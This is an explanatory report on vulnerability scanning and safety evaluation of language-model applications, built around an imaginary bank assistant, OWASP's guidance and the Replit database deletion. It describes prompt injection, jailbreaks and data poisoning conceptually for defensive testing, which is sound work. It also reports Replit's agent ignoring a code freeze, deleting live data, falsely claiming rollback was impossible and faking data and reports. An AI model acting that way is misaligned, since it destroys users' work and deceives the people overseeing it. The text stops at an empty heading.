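# Vulnerability scanning and safety evaluation of language-model applications

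## What is tested in a language-model application, and the two ways of testing it

A language-model application is a product built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text that continues or answers it. The product also includes the written instructions, documents, links to other software, filters, and the screen where people type. Examples include customer-service assistants, email assistants and coding agents. These applications fail in two broad ways. Someone may attack the application, for instance to get at data it can reach, or the application may give an insulting, unfair or false answer to a person who only asked a question.

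Developers look for these failures through vulnerability scanning and safety evaluation. Vulnerability scanning automatically sends known or generated attacks to a system and reports which succeed. Safety evaluation measures how often a system's answers would harm or mislead its users or other people affected by them. This distinction resembles an older one between security and safety. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, an essay from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes AI security as defending systems against malicious actors and AI safety as reducing harm from misuse or malfunction. Some AI security researchers instead consider security the part of safety that assumes an intelligent attacker, according to the trade news site SecurityBrief.

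### The parts of a bank's assistant

An imaginary bank lets customers log in and type questions to an assistant. The bank rents the model from a developer and builds the rest itself. It wrote the system instructions (also called a system prompt), which customers never see and which go to the model ahead of every conversation. These might limit the assistant to the bank's own products and require a polite tone. A search component finds pages in the bank's fee schedule and terms that are relevant to a question and adds them to the model's input, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation. The model can also use tools, which are ordinary pieces of software. One looks up balances, and another changes contact details. Filters check the customer's message and the assistant's answer, and can block or alter either. The user is normally a customer with a routine question.

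Suppose a customer asks what it costs to send 500 dollars to Canada, and whether her balance covers it. The application combines the system instructions, the relevant page of the fee schedule and her question into one text and sends it to the model. The model outputs a request for the balance tool in a fixed format. The application runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The model now outputs an answer, which passes the filter and appears on her screen. Engineers usually call an application an agent when it repeats this loop to complete a task.

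The bank's instructions, the fee schedule and the customer's words all reach the model as text through the same channel, and the model has no separate input for instructions. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces many weaknesses of such applications to this fact.

The harm a bad output can cause depends on the rest of the application. A model on its own takes in bytes and returns bytes, but if it is connected to a tool that changes customers' phone numbers, a wrong output can cost a customer her savings. The software company Red Hat therefore advises security analysts to look at the whole system and to treat the model's output as untrusted until something has checked it.

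### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security testers judge damage by the CIA triad of confidentiality, integrity and availability. *Data Integrity*, a NIST guide on ransomware (Cawthra, Ekstrom and colleagues, 2020), calls these properties the pillars of information security. Their usual definitions come from US federal law. *FIPS 199*, Clayton State University's summary of the federal standard that uses these definitions, pairs each with the corresponding loss.

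A loss of confidentiality is the unauthorized disclosure of information, as when a customer gets the assistant to display a stranger's balance. A loss of integrity is the unauthorized modification or destruction of information. For example, a fraudster might get the assistant to change the phone number to which the bank sends someone else's security codes. A loss of availability means that people cannot get timely and reliable access to the system. An attacker could cause this by tying up the assistant with requests that set off very long tasks, leaving other customers without answers.

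Vassilev and colleagues extend the triad in two ways for models that generate text. They count it as an integrity violation when an attacker makes the system's output serve his own purpose, even if no record changes. They also add a fourth goal, misuse, in which the attacker gets around restrictions that the owner has placed on the system. A user who gets the bank's assistant to write a scam email has stolen no data, altered no account and slowed nobody down, so the original triad doesn't clearly cover what he did.

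### Vulnerabilities and the search for them

NIST's *vulnerability* glossary entry most often defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a system, its procedures, its controls or its implementation that a threat source could exploit or trigger. NIST's *threat source* entry covers both deliberate exploitation and situations that trigger a weakness by accident. Another definition in the *vulnerability* entry describes a flaw that could lead to a failure of confidentiality, integrity or availability.

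Suppose the bank's balance tool accepts any account number without checking that the account belongs to the logged-in customer. That is a vulnerability whether or not anyone has exploited it. Adding the check to the tool fixes it, with no change to the model.

A threat model sets out who might attack, what they want and what they can access. NIST's *threat modeling* entry describes it as a risk assessment that covers both the attack and the defence. Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers by what they control. Anyone who can type into the chat window has query access. Someone who can plant text in a document that the assistant will read has resource control. An attacker may also control part of the training data or the model's parameters. A bank that rents its model depends largely on the developer to guard against these last two kinds of attack.

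Once testers have a threat model, they can scan the application or run a penetration test. NIST's 2008 *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* describes a conventional scanner, which sends attack patterns to a system, compares the system's behaviour with the signatures of known vulnerabilities, and reports any matches. Scanning is fast, but it finds weaknesses one at a time and produces many false alarms and misses. In a penetration test, assessors mimic a real attack and exploit weaknesses, often several in combination, to prove that they exist.

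The bank's assistant shows why combinations matter. Say that anyone can coax it into revealing how the bank numbers its accounts. A scanner might rate that as trivial. It might also give a modest rating to the missing check in the balance tool, on the ground that account numbers are hard to guess. A penetration tester would put the two together and read strangers' balances. (Scanners for language models blur the division a little, since often the only way to learn whether an attack on a model works is to try it and read the answer.)

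Red teaming is a looser term. CSET traces its popularity to Cold War military simulations, in which the enemy side was red and the home side blue. Computer security specialists adopted the term, and AI developers later used it for testing in which people or tools look for failures as an opponent or a troublesome user would. In a public red-teaming contest at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023, the challenges ranged from making a model confidently get a maths problem wrong to making it expose a fake credit card number. According to CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, participants in a workshop on AI testing generally agreed that red teaming involves adversarial methods, and acknowledged that it had no established best practices.

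### The main attacks

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It can work because the model receives the attacker's words in the same text as the bank's. Vassilev and colleagues compare it to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a website runs a visitor's input as a database command.

In a direct injection, the attacker is the user. For example, a customer types something that leads the assistant to ignore the bank's rule against discussing other people's accounts. In an indirect injection, the text arrives inside a document, email or web page. For example, a customer asks for a summary of an invoice from a fraudster, and the invoice contains instructions meant for the model. The customer has done nothing unusual and may well be the victim. Red Hat holds that nobody can patch prompt injection like an ordinary software flaw, because it results from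 how language models work. The bank can still limit the damage, for instance with the ownership check in the balance tool.

A jailbreak is user input meant to make a model produce content its developer has restricted, such as a scam email. A jailbreak that overrides the system instructions is also a prompt injection.

Data leakage means that confidential information appears in an answer, however it got there. It may have come from a tool, a retrieved document, the system instructions or text that the model memorized during training. An attacker can cause a leak deliberately, but an ordinary question can also cause one by accident.

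Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker slips material into a model's training data so that the model misbehaves later, perhaps only when a certain phrase appears. If the bank trained its assistant further on old customer chats, a fraudster could add such material through his own chats. Planting a false page among the documents the assistant searches has a similar effect without any training.

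### Failures with no attacker

The assistant can also do harm when no one is attacking it. Vassilev and colleagues leave flaws of this kind, such as inaccuracy, out of their taxonomy because no adversary causes them.

Toxicity is insulting, demeaning, threatening or hateful content. An example is an answer that mocks a customer for being bad with money when she asks for the third time why she paid an overdraft fee.

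Bias is a systematic difference in how a system treats or describes people because of the group they belong or seem to belong to. For example, suppose two customers with the same income and credit history ask about a car loan. The one with a local-sounding name gets a link to the application form, and the one with a foreign-sounding name gets advice to open a savings account first. Either answer might look reasonable alone, so a tester can identify the bias only by comparing the answers and finding the same pattern over many such pairs.

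Hallucination is content that is false, or that the system's sources do not support, presented as fact. For example, the fee schedule lists a transfer to Canada at 12 dollars, but the assistant says it is free. Mozilla.ai's blog post *What do you mean by AI testing...?* treats hallucination as a question of how much of an answer comes from the documents the model is meant to use, how much comes from its training, and how much is just words that fit nicely into a sentence. An error is harder to classify when the assistant correctly quotes an out-of-date fee schedule, because the answer is false but the model has invented nothing.

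Interaction risk is the risk of harm from the content of a system's answers. Broadly defined, it includes toxicity, bias and hallucination, though OWASP, a foundation that publishes software security guidance, lists hallucination separately.

### What a scan and an evaluation consist of

A scan needs an attacker's goal, a set of attempts and a success criterion. Suppose the goal is to read another customer's balance. The testers create a dummy account with a balance that no answer would contain by chance, such as $48,213.77. The scanner logs in as a different customer, sends 500 attempts through the chat window and records a success whenever that number appears in an answer. *What do you mean by AI testing...?* divides the work into three phases: the tool creates the attacks, preferably from sample questions supplied by the application's owner, then sends them and analyses the answers, and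 finally returns the aggregated results.

The usual summary figure is the attack success rate:

attack success rate = successful attempts ÷ all attempts

If 3 of the 500 attempts succeed, the rate is 0.6 percent. This rate depends on which attacks are included, because the attempts are not a sample from any larger population. Adding 500 useless attacks would lower it to 0.3 percent without making the assistant any harder to exploit. An attacker needs only one attack that works, and can repeat it. Because models often vary their output, an attack with a 1 percent chance of success per try has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A scan with no successes shows only that these attacks failed on this occasion. Vassilev and colleagues warn that current evaluations of this kind may underestimate what an attacker with more time, resources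 or luck could find.

In a safety evaluation, testers give the application a sample of realistic inputs, score each answer by a rule and calculate the failure rate. TDWI's *AI Red-Teaming* (2026) describes the standard form as running a model on a benchmark dataset and measuring how often its outputs are correct or appropriate. The bank might draw 2,000 questions about fees from its chat records, remove the names, put the questions to the assistant and compare every amount in the answers with the fee schedule.

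failure rate = failing answers ÷ all answers in the sample

Suppose 30 answers are wrong, which is 1.5 percent. Because the questions are a random sample of what customers ask, the true rate is probably between about 1 and 2 percent. If customers ask 10,000 such questions a day, the bank should expect about 100 to 200 wrong answers daily. Unlike the scan, which a single stolen balance would decide, this test requires the bank to choose an error rate it can accept, based on how much an error harms the customer. The inference fails if the sample is unlike the real traffic. For example, questions written by the bank's own staff would probably be clearer than the ones customers type on a phone.

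The scoring rule has to suit the failure. Testers need a reference document to identify a false fee, but they can often score toxicity from one answer and its context. To measure bias, they send matched questions that differ only in, for example, the customer's name, and compare how often each group gets the link to the loan application.

Both tests rely on an evaluator, which is the rule, classifier, model or person that decides whether an answer counts as a failure. One line of code can check whether a reply contains 48,213.77, but deciding whether a reply about overdraft fees is demeaning takes judgment. Testers may leave that decision to people or to another language model, preferably not the one being tested. The evaluator's errors affect the measured failure rate. If it misses half of the toxic answers and raises no false alarms, the bank will measure half the true rate of toxic answers.

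## OWASP's proposal of 2024 and guide of 2025: scanning and evaluation as separate tasks

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation whose volunteers write free guidance on software security. Its best-known publications are Top 10 lists, which rank the most serious risks to a particular kind of software. One of these lists covers applications built on language models. In June 2024 Krishna Sankar and Sandy Dunn, two members of the group behind that list, proposed a companion project to show developers how to test for the risks on it.

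In *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation Guidelines Initiative*, Sankar and Dunn (2024) called red teaming of generative AI "still a black art", with no standard tests and no agreed way to interpret the results or act on them. Their third draft, dated 14 June, splits the work into vulnerability scanning and two kinds of evaluation.

### The three tasks

Vulnerability scanning, which Sankar and Dunn group with adversarial attacks, deals with prompt and data risk. It follows the CIA triad and protects the operator, the organisation that runs the application. For the bank's assistant, this would be the scan that tries 500 times to read a stranger's balance.

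Evaluations for interaction risk protect users from harms such as bias, toxicity and misinformation. The bank would check whether the assistant mocks customers who ask about overdraft fees or steers people with foreign-sounding names away from loans. Evaluations for knowledge risk concern users' trust in what the system tells them, which problems such as hallucination and irrelevant answers can damage. The bank would compare the fees the assistant quotes with its fee schedule.

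Sankar and Dunn call this a triad of security, safety and trust. The triad doesn't sort failures by a single principle, because security and safety are about who gets hurt, whereas trust is something users have or lose. A customer who pays 12 dollars for a transfer the assistant called free has lost money as well as confidence, so her case fits under safety at least as well as under trust. Security also protects customers as well as the operator, since the stranger whose balance leaks is a customer too.

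Sankar and Dunn wanted the tasks to be linked. Red teams would start from existing evaluation suites, such as the British government's Inspect, and then test the whole application. Their findings would help build better evaluations. Sankar and Dunn also described all three tasks as dimensions of AI red teaming, so the name was used broadly from the start, which later caused some confusion.

### Sotiropoulos's reason for the split

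Sankar and Dunn credit the distinction between scanning and evaluation to John Sotiropoulos, the project's lead for standards alignment, who had commented on their second draft. As they paraphrase him, vulnerabilities belong with adversarial attacks and the CIA triad, and will emerge regardless of improvements to the model, such as retrieval and fine-tuning (further training on selected examples). They offer no evidence for this. Their sentence also combines claims about the cause, remedy and persistence of vulnerabilities, any of which could be true without the others.

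The claim about cause is that security failures come from an adversary, while bias and hallucination can occur without one. Testing it would require recording whether an attacker took part in each of a large set of incidents. The claim would be supported if data theft nearly always involved an attacker and false answers almost never did.

OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation*, the entry on false answers in the 2025 Top 10, suggests that developers can't reliably infer what kind of flaw to look for from whether an attacker is involved. In one of its scenarios, attackers find out which non-existent software packages coding assistants tend to recommend, publish malicious packages under those names, and wait for developers to install them. In the other, a company releases an inaccurate medical chatbot and patients are harmed without any attacker being involved. The flaw in both scenarios is a plausible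 false answer.

A fair test of the claim that retrieval and fine-tuning reduce hallucination or bias but leave vulnerabilities unchanged would change one thing in one application and measure both kinds of failure before and after. Suppose the bank's assistant had no search component, got 6 percent of fees wrong, and disclosed a balance in 30 of 5,000 attacks. Adding the search component cuts the wrong fees to 1.5 percent. The claim holds up if about 30 attacks in 5,000 still succeed, but it becomes doubtful if only 2 do. The bank could then add the ownership check to its balance tool and see whether this stops the leaks without changing the rate of wrong fees.

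OWASP's guidance supports part of this. It recommends both retrieval and fine-tuning against misinformation. But *AI security testing*, a chapter of OWASP's online reference on AI security, treats retrieval as a second input channel that needs separate tests, because an attacker may plant text in the retrieved documents. Adding retrieval could therefore make the bank's assistant both more accurate and easier to attack, which is a stronger point than Sotiropoulos made.

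However, Sankar and Dunn expected red teaming to lead to fine-tuning and better retrieval as well as filters, which is hard to reconcile with a strict division of remedies. Measurement is needed to determine whether better safeguards reduce the number of successful attacks. The MLCommons benchmarks are relevant because they test the same hazards with and without an attack.

The boldest claim is that vulnerabilities will persist. Its weak form, that some will always remain, is nearly trivial and gives no reason to treat vulnerabilities differently from hallucinations, some of which will also remain. The stronger form is that attackers adapt. A fraudster rephrases questions to defeat last month's fix, unlike customers who ask about transfer fees. Testing this would require repeated scans over several generations of models, with new attacks each time, alongside repeated evaluations on ordinary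 questions. Reusing old attacks would make newer models look safer than they are, since their developers may have trained them to resist those attacks.

Incident counts can't show whether prompt injection is the biggest risk. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, prompt injection wouldn't make the 2026 Top 10 if incidents alone decided the ranking, yet practitioners put it first. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to stop injection, so fewer clean cases reach a public database. That may well be right, but the count would be just as low if practitioners overrated the danger.

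The case for separate tests holds however well future models resist injection. Testers can't estimate the error rate on ordinary questions by searching for one working attack, and they are unlikely to find that attack by sampling ordinary questions.

### The guide of January 2025

OWASP invited volunteers to join the project in September 2024 with a blog post, *Red Teaming* (2024). The post still gave a red teaming method and standardized evaluations as two goals, but it also counted finding bias and preventing hallucinations as parts of red teaming. Members of the working group discussed a separate guide to testing for the Top 10 risks in their slides from that autumn, OWASP's *AI Red Teaming Initiative* (2024). One note in the slides calls such a guide "arguably more pen testing" and adds that many executives don't know the difference.

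OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (January 2025), to which Sankar and Dunn contributed, keeps their triad but calls all the work red teaming. OWASP defines red teaming as a structured search for gaps in safety, security, trust and performance. So that the term covers all this work, OWASP widens the idea of an adversary to include the model and its output.

That wording is a stretch, because an adversary picks the input most likely to do damage and tries another when it fails, and a model that misquotes a fee does neither. A tester who took the wording literally might look for the single worst answer about fees, when the bank needs to know how many of its 10,000 daily questions get a wrong answer. OWASP puts it better when it says that red teams should take the view of an affected user as well as that of an attacker.

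The guide covers six risks. Adversarial attack risk includes prompt injection. Alignment risk concerns answers that conflict with the organisation's values, and data risk covers leaks and poisoning. Interaction risk includes hate speech, abuse, profanity and toxicity. Knowledge risk includes hallucination, disinformation and misinformation, which was under interaction risk in 2024. Agent risk arises when a model can act through tools. It is unclear where bias belongs, because OWASP lists biased responses under interaction risk but also begins the heading over its description of knowledge risk with the word "bias".

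### Four phases

OWASP divides the testing into four phases by the part of the application being tested. The model phase covers the model alone. The implementation phase adds what the builder puts around it, such as the system instructions, the search component and the filters. The system phase covers the rest of the deployed software and its suppliers, and the runtime phase covers the people and other programs that use the application once it is running.

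OWASP gives each phase a long checklist. The table below sorts examples from these checklists by whether the tester has to act as an attacker, a distinction that OWASP doesn't make in the checklists.

| Phase | Tests that simulate an attack | Tests that can do without an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Extracting training data or system instructions; jailbreaks; prompt injection | Demographic bias; stereotypes; hate speech |
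| Implementation | Poisoning the documents that the application searches; evading filters; getting past access controls | Whether the filters work equally well in different languages |
| System | Getting the application to run an attacker's code; using up its computing resources or budget | Errors that spread from one component to others; recovery from a failure |
| Runtime | Passing an injection through a member of staff; impersonating someone with authority | Staff who trust the system too much; the effect of hallucinated content on other systems |

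Every phase includes both kinds of test, although attacks take up most of the checklists. A bank that rents its model, for example, has little control over the training data, but it can test the model for bias before signing a contract. It could then plant a harmless false page among its own documents to see whether the assistant repeats it, and later track how often staff approve the assistant's suggestions without reading them.

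The four checklists do not include a count of false answers to ordinary questions. The closest items concern hallucinated content that reaches other systems, and attackers who exploit an agent's hallucinations. OWASP recommends automated checks of factual accuracy in a later chapter on techniques and lists suitable metrics in an appendix. But a bank that used only the checklists could complete them all without noticing that its assistant wrongly tells customers a transfer to Canada is free.

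The phases do help teams decide where to fix a problem. OWASP argues that some problems are best fixed in the model and others in the system around it, and that testers should check whether a weakness found in the model still matters in the finished application. For example, a model might reveal any account number it receives, but that matters much less if the balance tool never gives it another customer's number.

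### Toxicity and bias as "adversarial robustness"

OWASP lists "adversarial robustness issues such as toxicity, bias, alignment" among the example results of the model phase. The checklist for the same phase instead places bias and hate speech under socio-technological harm, and has a separate heading for adversarial robustness, with items such as new attack patterns and combinations of attacks.

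For toxicity, the label is partly right, because testers often have to provoke a system before it insults anyone. Suppose the bank's assistant gives a demeaning answer to 5 in 100 people who provoke it and to 1 in 20,000 who don't. The bank should know both rates, and a single "toxicity" finding would leave one out.

The label "adversarial robustness" is misleading for bias. OWASP itself describes a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues, who found that language models recommended markedly different jobs to people depending on whether the text was in Standard American English or African American English. The models also leaned towards different decisions in simulated criminal cases. Because nobody had attacked the models, a reader who saw such a result filed under adversarial robustness would look for stronger defences against attackers, which would not help the people affected by the bias.

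OWASP separates the two tasks further in its appendix on metrics. For attacks, it lists the attack success rate and the detection rate, which is the share of attacks that the defences flag. For fairness, it lists measures that compare groups, such as the statistical parity difference, which is the gap between two groups' rates of a favourable outcome, and disparate impact, which is usually the ratio of those rates. Suppose the assistant sends the link to the loan application to 60 of 100 customers with local-sounding names and to 45 of 100 with foreign-sounding ones. The difference is 15 percentage points and the ratio is 45 ÷ 60 = 0.75. An attack success rate cannot measure this gap, because no single answer is a success or a failure.

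In the guide, OWASP also asks how testers can tell the damage done by an attacker from the ordinary errors of a model that is right a little over 90 percent of the time. This problem affects both tasks. OWASP advises testers to repeat each attack and set a threshold, such as flagging a prompt that works after 15 attempts. But testers also need a baseline from the same questions without the attack, so a scan for attacks on accuracy depends on an earlier evaluation. If the assistant misquotes 1.5 percent of fees normally and 1.6 percent during an attack meant to cause misquotes, the attack probably had no effect.

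### Is hallucination a knowledge risk or an interaction risk?

OWASP files hallucination under knowledge risk because that category covers whether an answer is true, relevant and supported by its sources. Anyone who defines interaction risk as harm from the content of answers has to include hallucination there, since a misstated fee reaches the customer through the answer's content, just as an insult does. Both definitions are reasonable, but the first sorts failures by what went wrong in the system and the second by how the harm reaches a person.

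Sankar and Dunn had another reason to treat hallucination separately. They considered it a defect in some applications but useful in others, such as drug discovery and marketing, where people want a model to propose things that no source contains. They concluded that filtering out all hallucination would not solve the problem. By contrast, probably no owner would want an assistant to be biased against some of its customers.

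Other organisations differ on where to draw the boundary. IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, separates tests for hallucination and inaccuracy from tests for bias and for undesirable content, much as OWASP does. Mozilla.ai's *What do you mean by AI testing...?* includes hallucination among the risk categories that vulnerability scanning tools probe for.

How the bank classifies hallucination affects its test plan. If it lists hallucination next to toxicity, it may buy a general set of provocative prompts and use a classifier to check the answers. A classifier trained to recognise abuse will pass "Transfers to Canada are free" whether or not it is true. If the bank lists hallucination as a knowledge risk, it will draw questions from its own business, involve someone who knows the fees, and compare the answers with the documents.

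OWASP suggests three checks for applications that search documents, which it calls the RAG (retrieval-augmented generation) triad. Context relevance is whether the search found the right page, groundedness is whether that page supports the answer, and answer relevance is whether the answer addresses the question. Together they show where a failure began. If the search returned the fees for domestic transfers, the bank should repair the search. If it returned the right page and the answer was still "free", the fault lies in the model or its instructions. None of the three checks catches an out-of-date fee schedule, so the bank also has to compare its documents with the fees it charges.

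The knowledge label has a drawback too, because it makes a false answer look like a product-quality problem. A busy team may put off fixing such a problem, even though the false answer could harm a customer more than any insult would. A sensible plan would be to test hallucination with the methods for knowledge risk and rate each error by the harm it could do to the user.

Some failures fit neither label well. OWASP describes a team that tested a car maker's chatbot, built for Japan, by asking for the legal blood alcohol limit for drivers. When asked in English, the chatbot answered from the laws of English-speaking jurisdictions, which is wrong for a driver in Japan. OWASP puts this case under bias but admits that it may be slightly off-topic there. The answer may have been accurate for another country, and the testers found the problem without an attack, by asking in two languages.

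### OWASP's position in late 2026

OWASP now uses the word "vulnerability" for both kinds of failure. OWASP (2025) called toxicity and bias "model-level vulnerabilities" in *Announcing the OWASP Gen AI Red Teaming Guide*, and its Top 10 entry on misinformation describes false answers as a core vulnerability. NIST's usual definition allows this use, because it includes weaknesses that someone could trigger by accident. But if scanning and evaluation both look for vulnerabilities, the word no longer distinguishes them.

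In November 2025 a different OWASP project published the *AI Testing Guide*, which has a wider aim. OWASP (2025) states in it that "Security is not sufficient" and makes trustworthiness the overall goal of testing, whereas trust was one part of Sankar and Dunn's triad. The guide's repository has separate numbered tests for prompt injection, data leaks, content bias, hallucination and toxic output, all in the same chapter on applications. According to Practical DevSecOps' *OWASP AI Testing Guide Explained*, the guide is based on the domains of security, privacy and responsible AI.

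The chapter on AI security testing draws a firmer line. As of August 2026, it distinguishes between conventional security testing, validation of a model's performance on a set of intended inputs and outputs, and AI security testing, which simulates attacks. The distinction depends on what the tester does, not on the content of the answer. Offensive language and misinformation count as possible results of a successful prompt injection, and the tester judges how serious they are in context. For example, if a user tricks a car dealer's chatbot into quoting a wrong price, the tester should ask whether the price would be legally binding. The same price in reply to an innocent question would fall under performance validation. Of OWASP's versions of the distinction, this is the easiest for a test team to apply, because the team always knows whether it is simulating an attack.

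OWASP still uses "red teaming" differently from page to page. *Red Teaming & Evaluation*, the project's page in 2026, defines the scope as security vulnerabilities, bias and user trust. OWASP's general page on AI red teaming lists only attacks, including prompt injection, jailbreaks, data extraction and the misuse of agents. A company that orders "red teaming as defined by OWASP" might therefore not get a test for bias, depending on which page its supplier read. The contract should specify which failures to test for and whether the testers will simulate an attacker.

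*OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (OWASP, 2026) was the first edition of the list to use evidence from real incidents. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs that the project had collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm from AI, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Misinformation rose from ninth place to seventh, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that it is among the top threats by number of incidents. The mix of sources probably explains much of this, since a false answer to an ordinary customer would normally appear in a database of harms rather than one of software vulnerabilities.

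SC World's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the full ranking of OWASP's main security list. Of the three interaction risks that Sankar and Dunn named, the list has an entry for misinformation but none for toxicity or bias. Hallucination, their example of a knowledge risk, is included under misinformation as one of its causes.

The new list is also relevant to the claim about remedies. Excessive agency, where an application has more tools or permissions than it needs, rose from sixth place to third. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it allows damaging actions after an unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output, so harm can occur with or without an attacker. In the statement accompanying the list (OWASP, 2026), Wilson urged developers to assume that AI "will sometimes fail or be fooled" and to put enforceable limits on what it can access and do.

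The ownership check in the bank's balance tool is a limit of this kind. It stops both a fraudster and a model that has mixed up two account numbers. In systems that take actions, the same limit can therefore prevent both attacks and accidents. Whether an accident, such as Replit's agent deleting a database, counts as a security failure depends on whether one defines security by intent or by effect. Limits on access do much less to control what a system tells people. An assistant with no tools can still quote the wrong fee, or send one customer to the loan form and another to a savings account.

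## The database deleted by Replit's agent: does a security failure need an attacker?

Replit runs an online service where people build software by describing it in ordinary language, a practice known as vibe coding. Its agent writes the code, runs it and manages the app's database. In July 2025 the agent deleted the live database of a customer, Jason Lemkin, who had told it to change nothing. Nobody had attacked the app, but this is the kind of damage that security teams work to prevent.

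### What the agent did

Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who start software companies. According to a Fast Company article quoted in the blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he had spent nine days with the agent building a front end (the screens people use in an app) for a database of business contacts. He then declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters against changes during freezes. But the freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and Replit had no mechanism to enforce it.

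LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reproduces Lemkin's posts on X, which date the deletion to late on 17 July. The agent said it had run a database command without asking. Such commands usually change a database's structure to match the code, and can delete tables in the process. The records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies disappeared. The agent could reach them because Replit apps then kept test and live data in one database, which SaaStr admits it hadn't realised.

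The agent also generated an explanation that it had panicked when its queries returned no results. SaaStr and Fortune (2025) both repeat this explanation, but it is poor evidence of what caused the deletion, because a language model can produce a plausible account of its own mistake whether or not that account is correct.

Its next messages could have done more harm than the command. According to them, rollback was impossible and every version of the database was gone. Neither was true. Replit's quick-start documentation already described a rollback that covers database changes, as The Stack pointed out, and the rollback worked. (Accounts differ on who recovered the data. Fortune credits Lemkin and Fast Company credits Replit.)

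The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) lists more of Lemkin's complaints from the same days. He wrote that the agent covered up bugs with fake data and fake reports, and said in a LinkedIn video that it had created a 4,000-record database of fictional people. On 20 July it broke another freeze, seconds after he posted that nobody could enforce one.

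Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that day that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". The company began giving each app separate development and production databases, so that the agent's experiments would not touch live data. It also made the agent search Replit's documentation, and promised a mode for planning without changing code. NDTV reported that Masad offered Lemkin a refund and promised a postmortem. Replit's list of product changes, *August 1, 2025* (2025), includes the agent's access to the documentation and a new display that makes the two databases easier to tell apart.

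As of December 2026, Replit's documentation states that the agent cannot modify the production database and reads only a copy of it. The agent can still change live data indirectly. If it deletes a column in the development database, the deletion reaches the live data when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval, but this safeguard is probably weaker for customers who chose the service because they can't read code. After the first round of fixes, SaaStr wrote that the planning mode still wouldn't truly enforce a freeze.

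By the US federal definitions, the app lost integrity when the agent destroyed records without authorization, and lost availability until the rollback. None of these accounts mentions a leak, so there seems to have been no loss of confidentiality.

Some described the episode as a safety problem and others as a security problem. Masad promised to improve the "safety and robustness" of Replit, whereas SaaStr called the same changes a security overhaul. In the AI Incident Database, an automated classification of *Incident 1152* puts it under "AI system safety, failures, and limitations" and marks it as unintentional, although the scheme also has a category for privacy and security.

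Similar cases have followed. The AI Incident Database points to one in which Google's Gemini command-line tool reportedly deleted a user's files after misinterpreting a sequence of commands. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) describes another, also without an attacker, in which Anthropic's Claude Code ran destructive commands during a server migration and deleted the production database of Alexey Grigorev, who runs the site DataTalks.Club.

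### Drawing the line by intent

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, would call the Replit deletion a safety failure. They define AI safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm to individuals, environments or institutions, despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. AI security is its ability to withstand intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations, and so preserve confidentiality, integrity and availability. For them, a security problem requires an asset worth protecting, an adversary, and a vulnerability the adversary can exploit. Lemkin's database was an asset and the missing barrier was a vulnerability, but there was no adversary.

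They illustrate the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may corrupt it, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number calculated from the message. Bob repeats the calculation on what he receives and compares the results. A simple checksum could add up the digits, so a payment of 120 dollars would give 1 + 2 + 0 = 3. If noise turns 120 into 720, Bob gets 9 instead of 3 and asks Alice to send the message again.

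Now suppose an adversary, Eve, controls the line. She changes 120 to 920 and replaces the checksum with 11, so the message passes Bob's test. Alice needs a message authentication code, which she calculates from the message and a secret key that only she and Bob know. Eve can change the amount, but without the key she can't produce the matching code. Bob receives the wrong amount whether noise or Eve changed it, but the two threats require different tools because only Eve reacts to the defence.

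This is a good argument for asking about intent when choosing a defence, since defences against accidents often fail against attackers. The analogy also implies, though Lin and colleagues don't draw this out, that defences against attackers can cover some accidents. An authentication code catches noise as well as Eve, because a corrupted message will almost certainly fail the test too. Replit's separate databases, like the ownership check in the bank's balance tool, work against both attackers and accidents.

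Intent is harder to use once something has gone wrong, because the victim may not yet know the cause. When Lemkin found his database gone, he did not know who or what had deleted it, and he wrote that there would be hell to pay if Replit had done it between his sessions. Whatever the cause, he immediately needed a backup and an end to the agent's write access.

The definition also depends on who can be an adversary. Lin and colleagues list hackers, criminal organisations, states and malicious insiders, all of them people, and they put misaligned objectives under safety. The fact that the agent acted against orders therefore doesn't change their conclusion. Anyone who thinks a model can itself be an adversary would have to reconsider whether the deletion was a security failure.

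### Drawing the line by effect

According to Red Hat, an application has a security vulnerability if it uses a model's output in a way that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability. This condition doesn't require an attacker, so Replit's agent meets it. The application ran a command that the model output, and the command deleted the records.

Under this definition, the builder focuses on the point where the application acts on the model's output. Red Hat gives the example of an application that has a model write code for a diagram and then runs the code. The code may contain defects however good the model is, so Red Hat suggests running it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little damage. An engineer can follow that advice without working out who might want to do harm.

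If a security failure doesn't need an attacker, any bug that loses data becomes a security matter, including many that security teams have never handled. How many other failures count depends largely on the definition of integrity. The federal definition concerns the modification or destruction of information, so a chatbot that gives a voter the wrong deadline has not violated integrity, since no record has changed. Every hallucination would be a security failure if integrity meant that information is correct. The 4,000 fictional people fall between these cases. They would be a hallucination if they appeared on a screen, but once the agent writes them into a database that people rely on, they are also a corruption of data.

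Lin and colleagues even classify prompt injection differently from Red Hat. They call it a security attack, while Red Hat calls it a safety issue in the model that can cause a security vulnerability in the surrounding application. A manager who asks for "the security findings" could therefore reasonably expect a different list depending on whose definition they follow.

### Combining the threat and the harm

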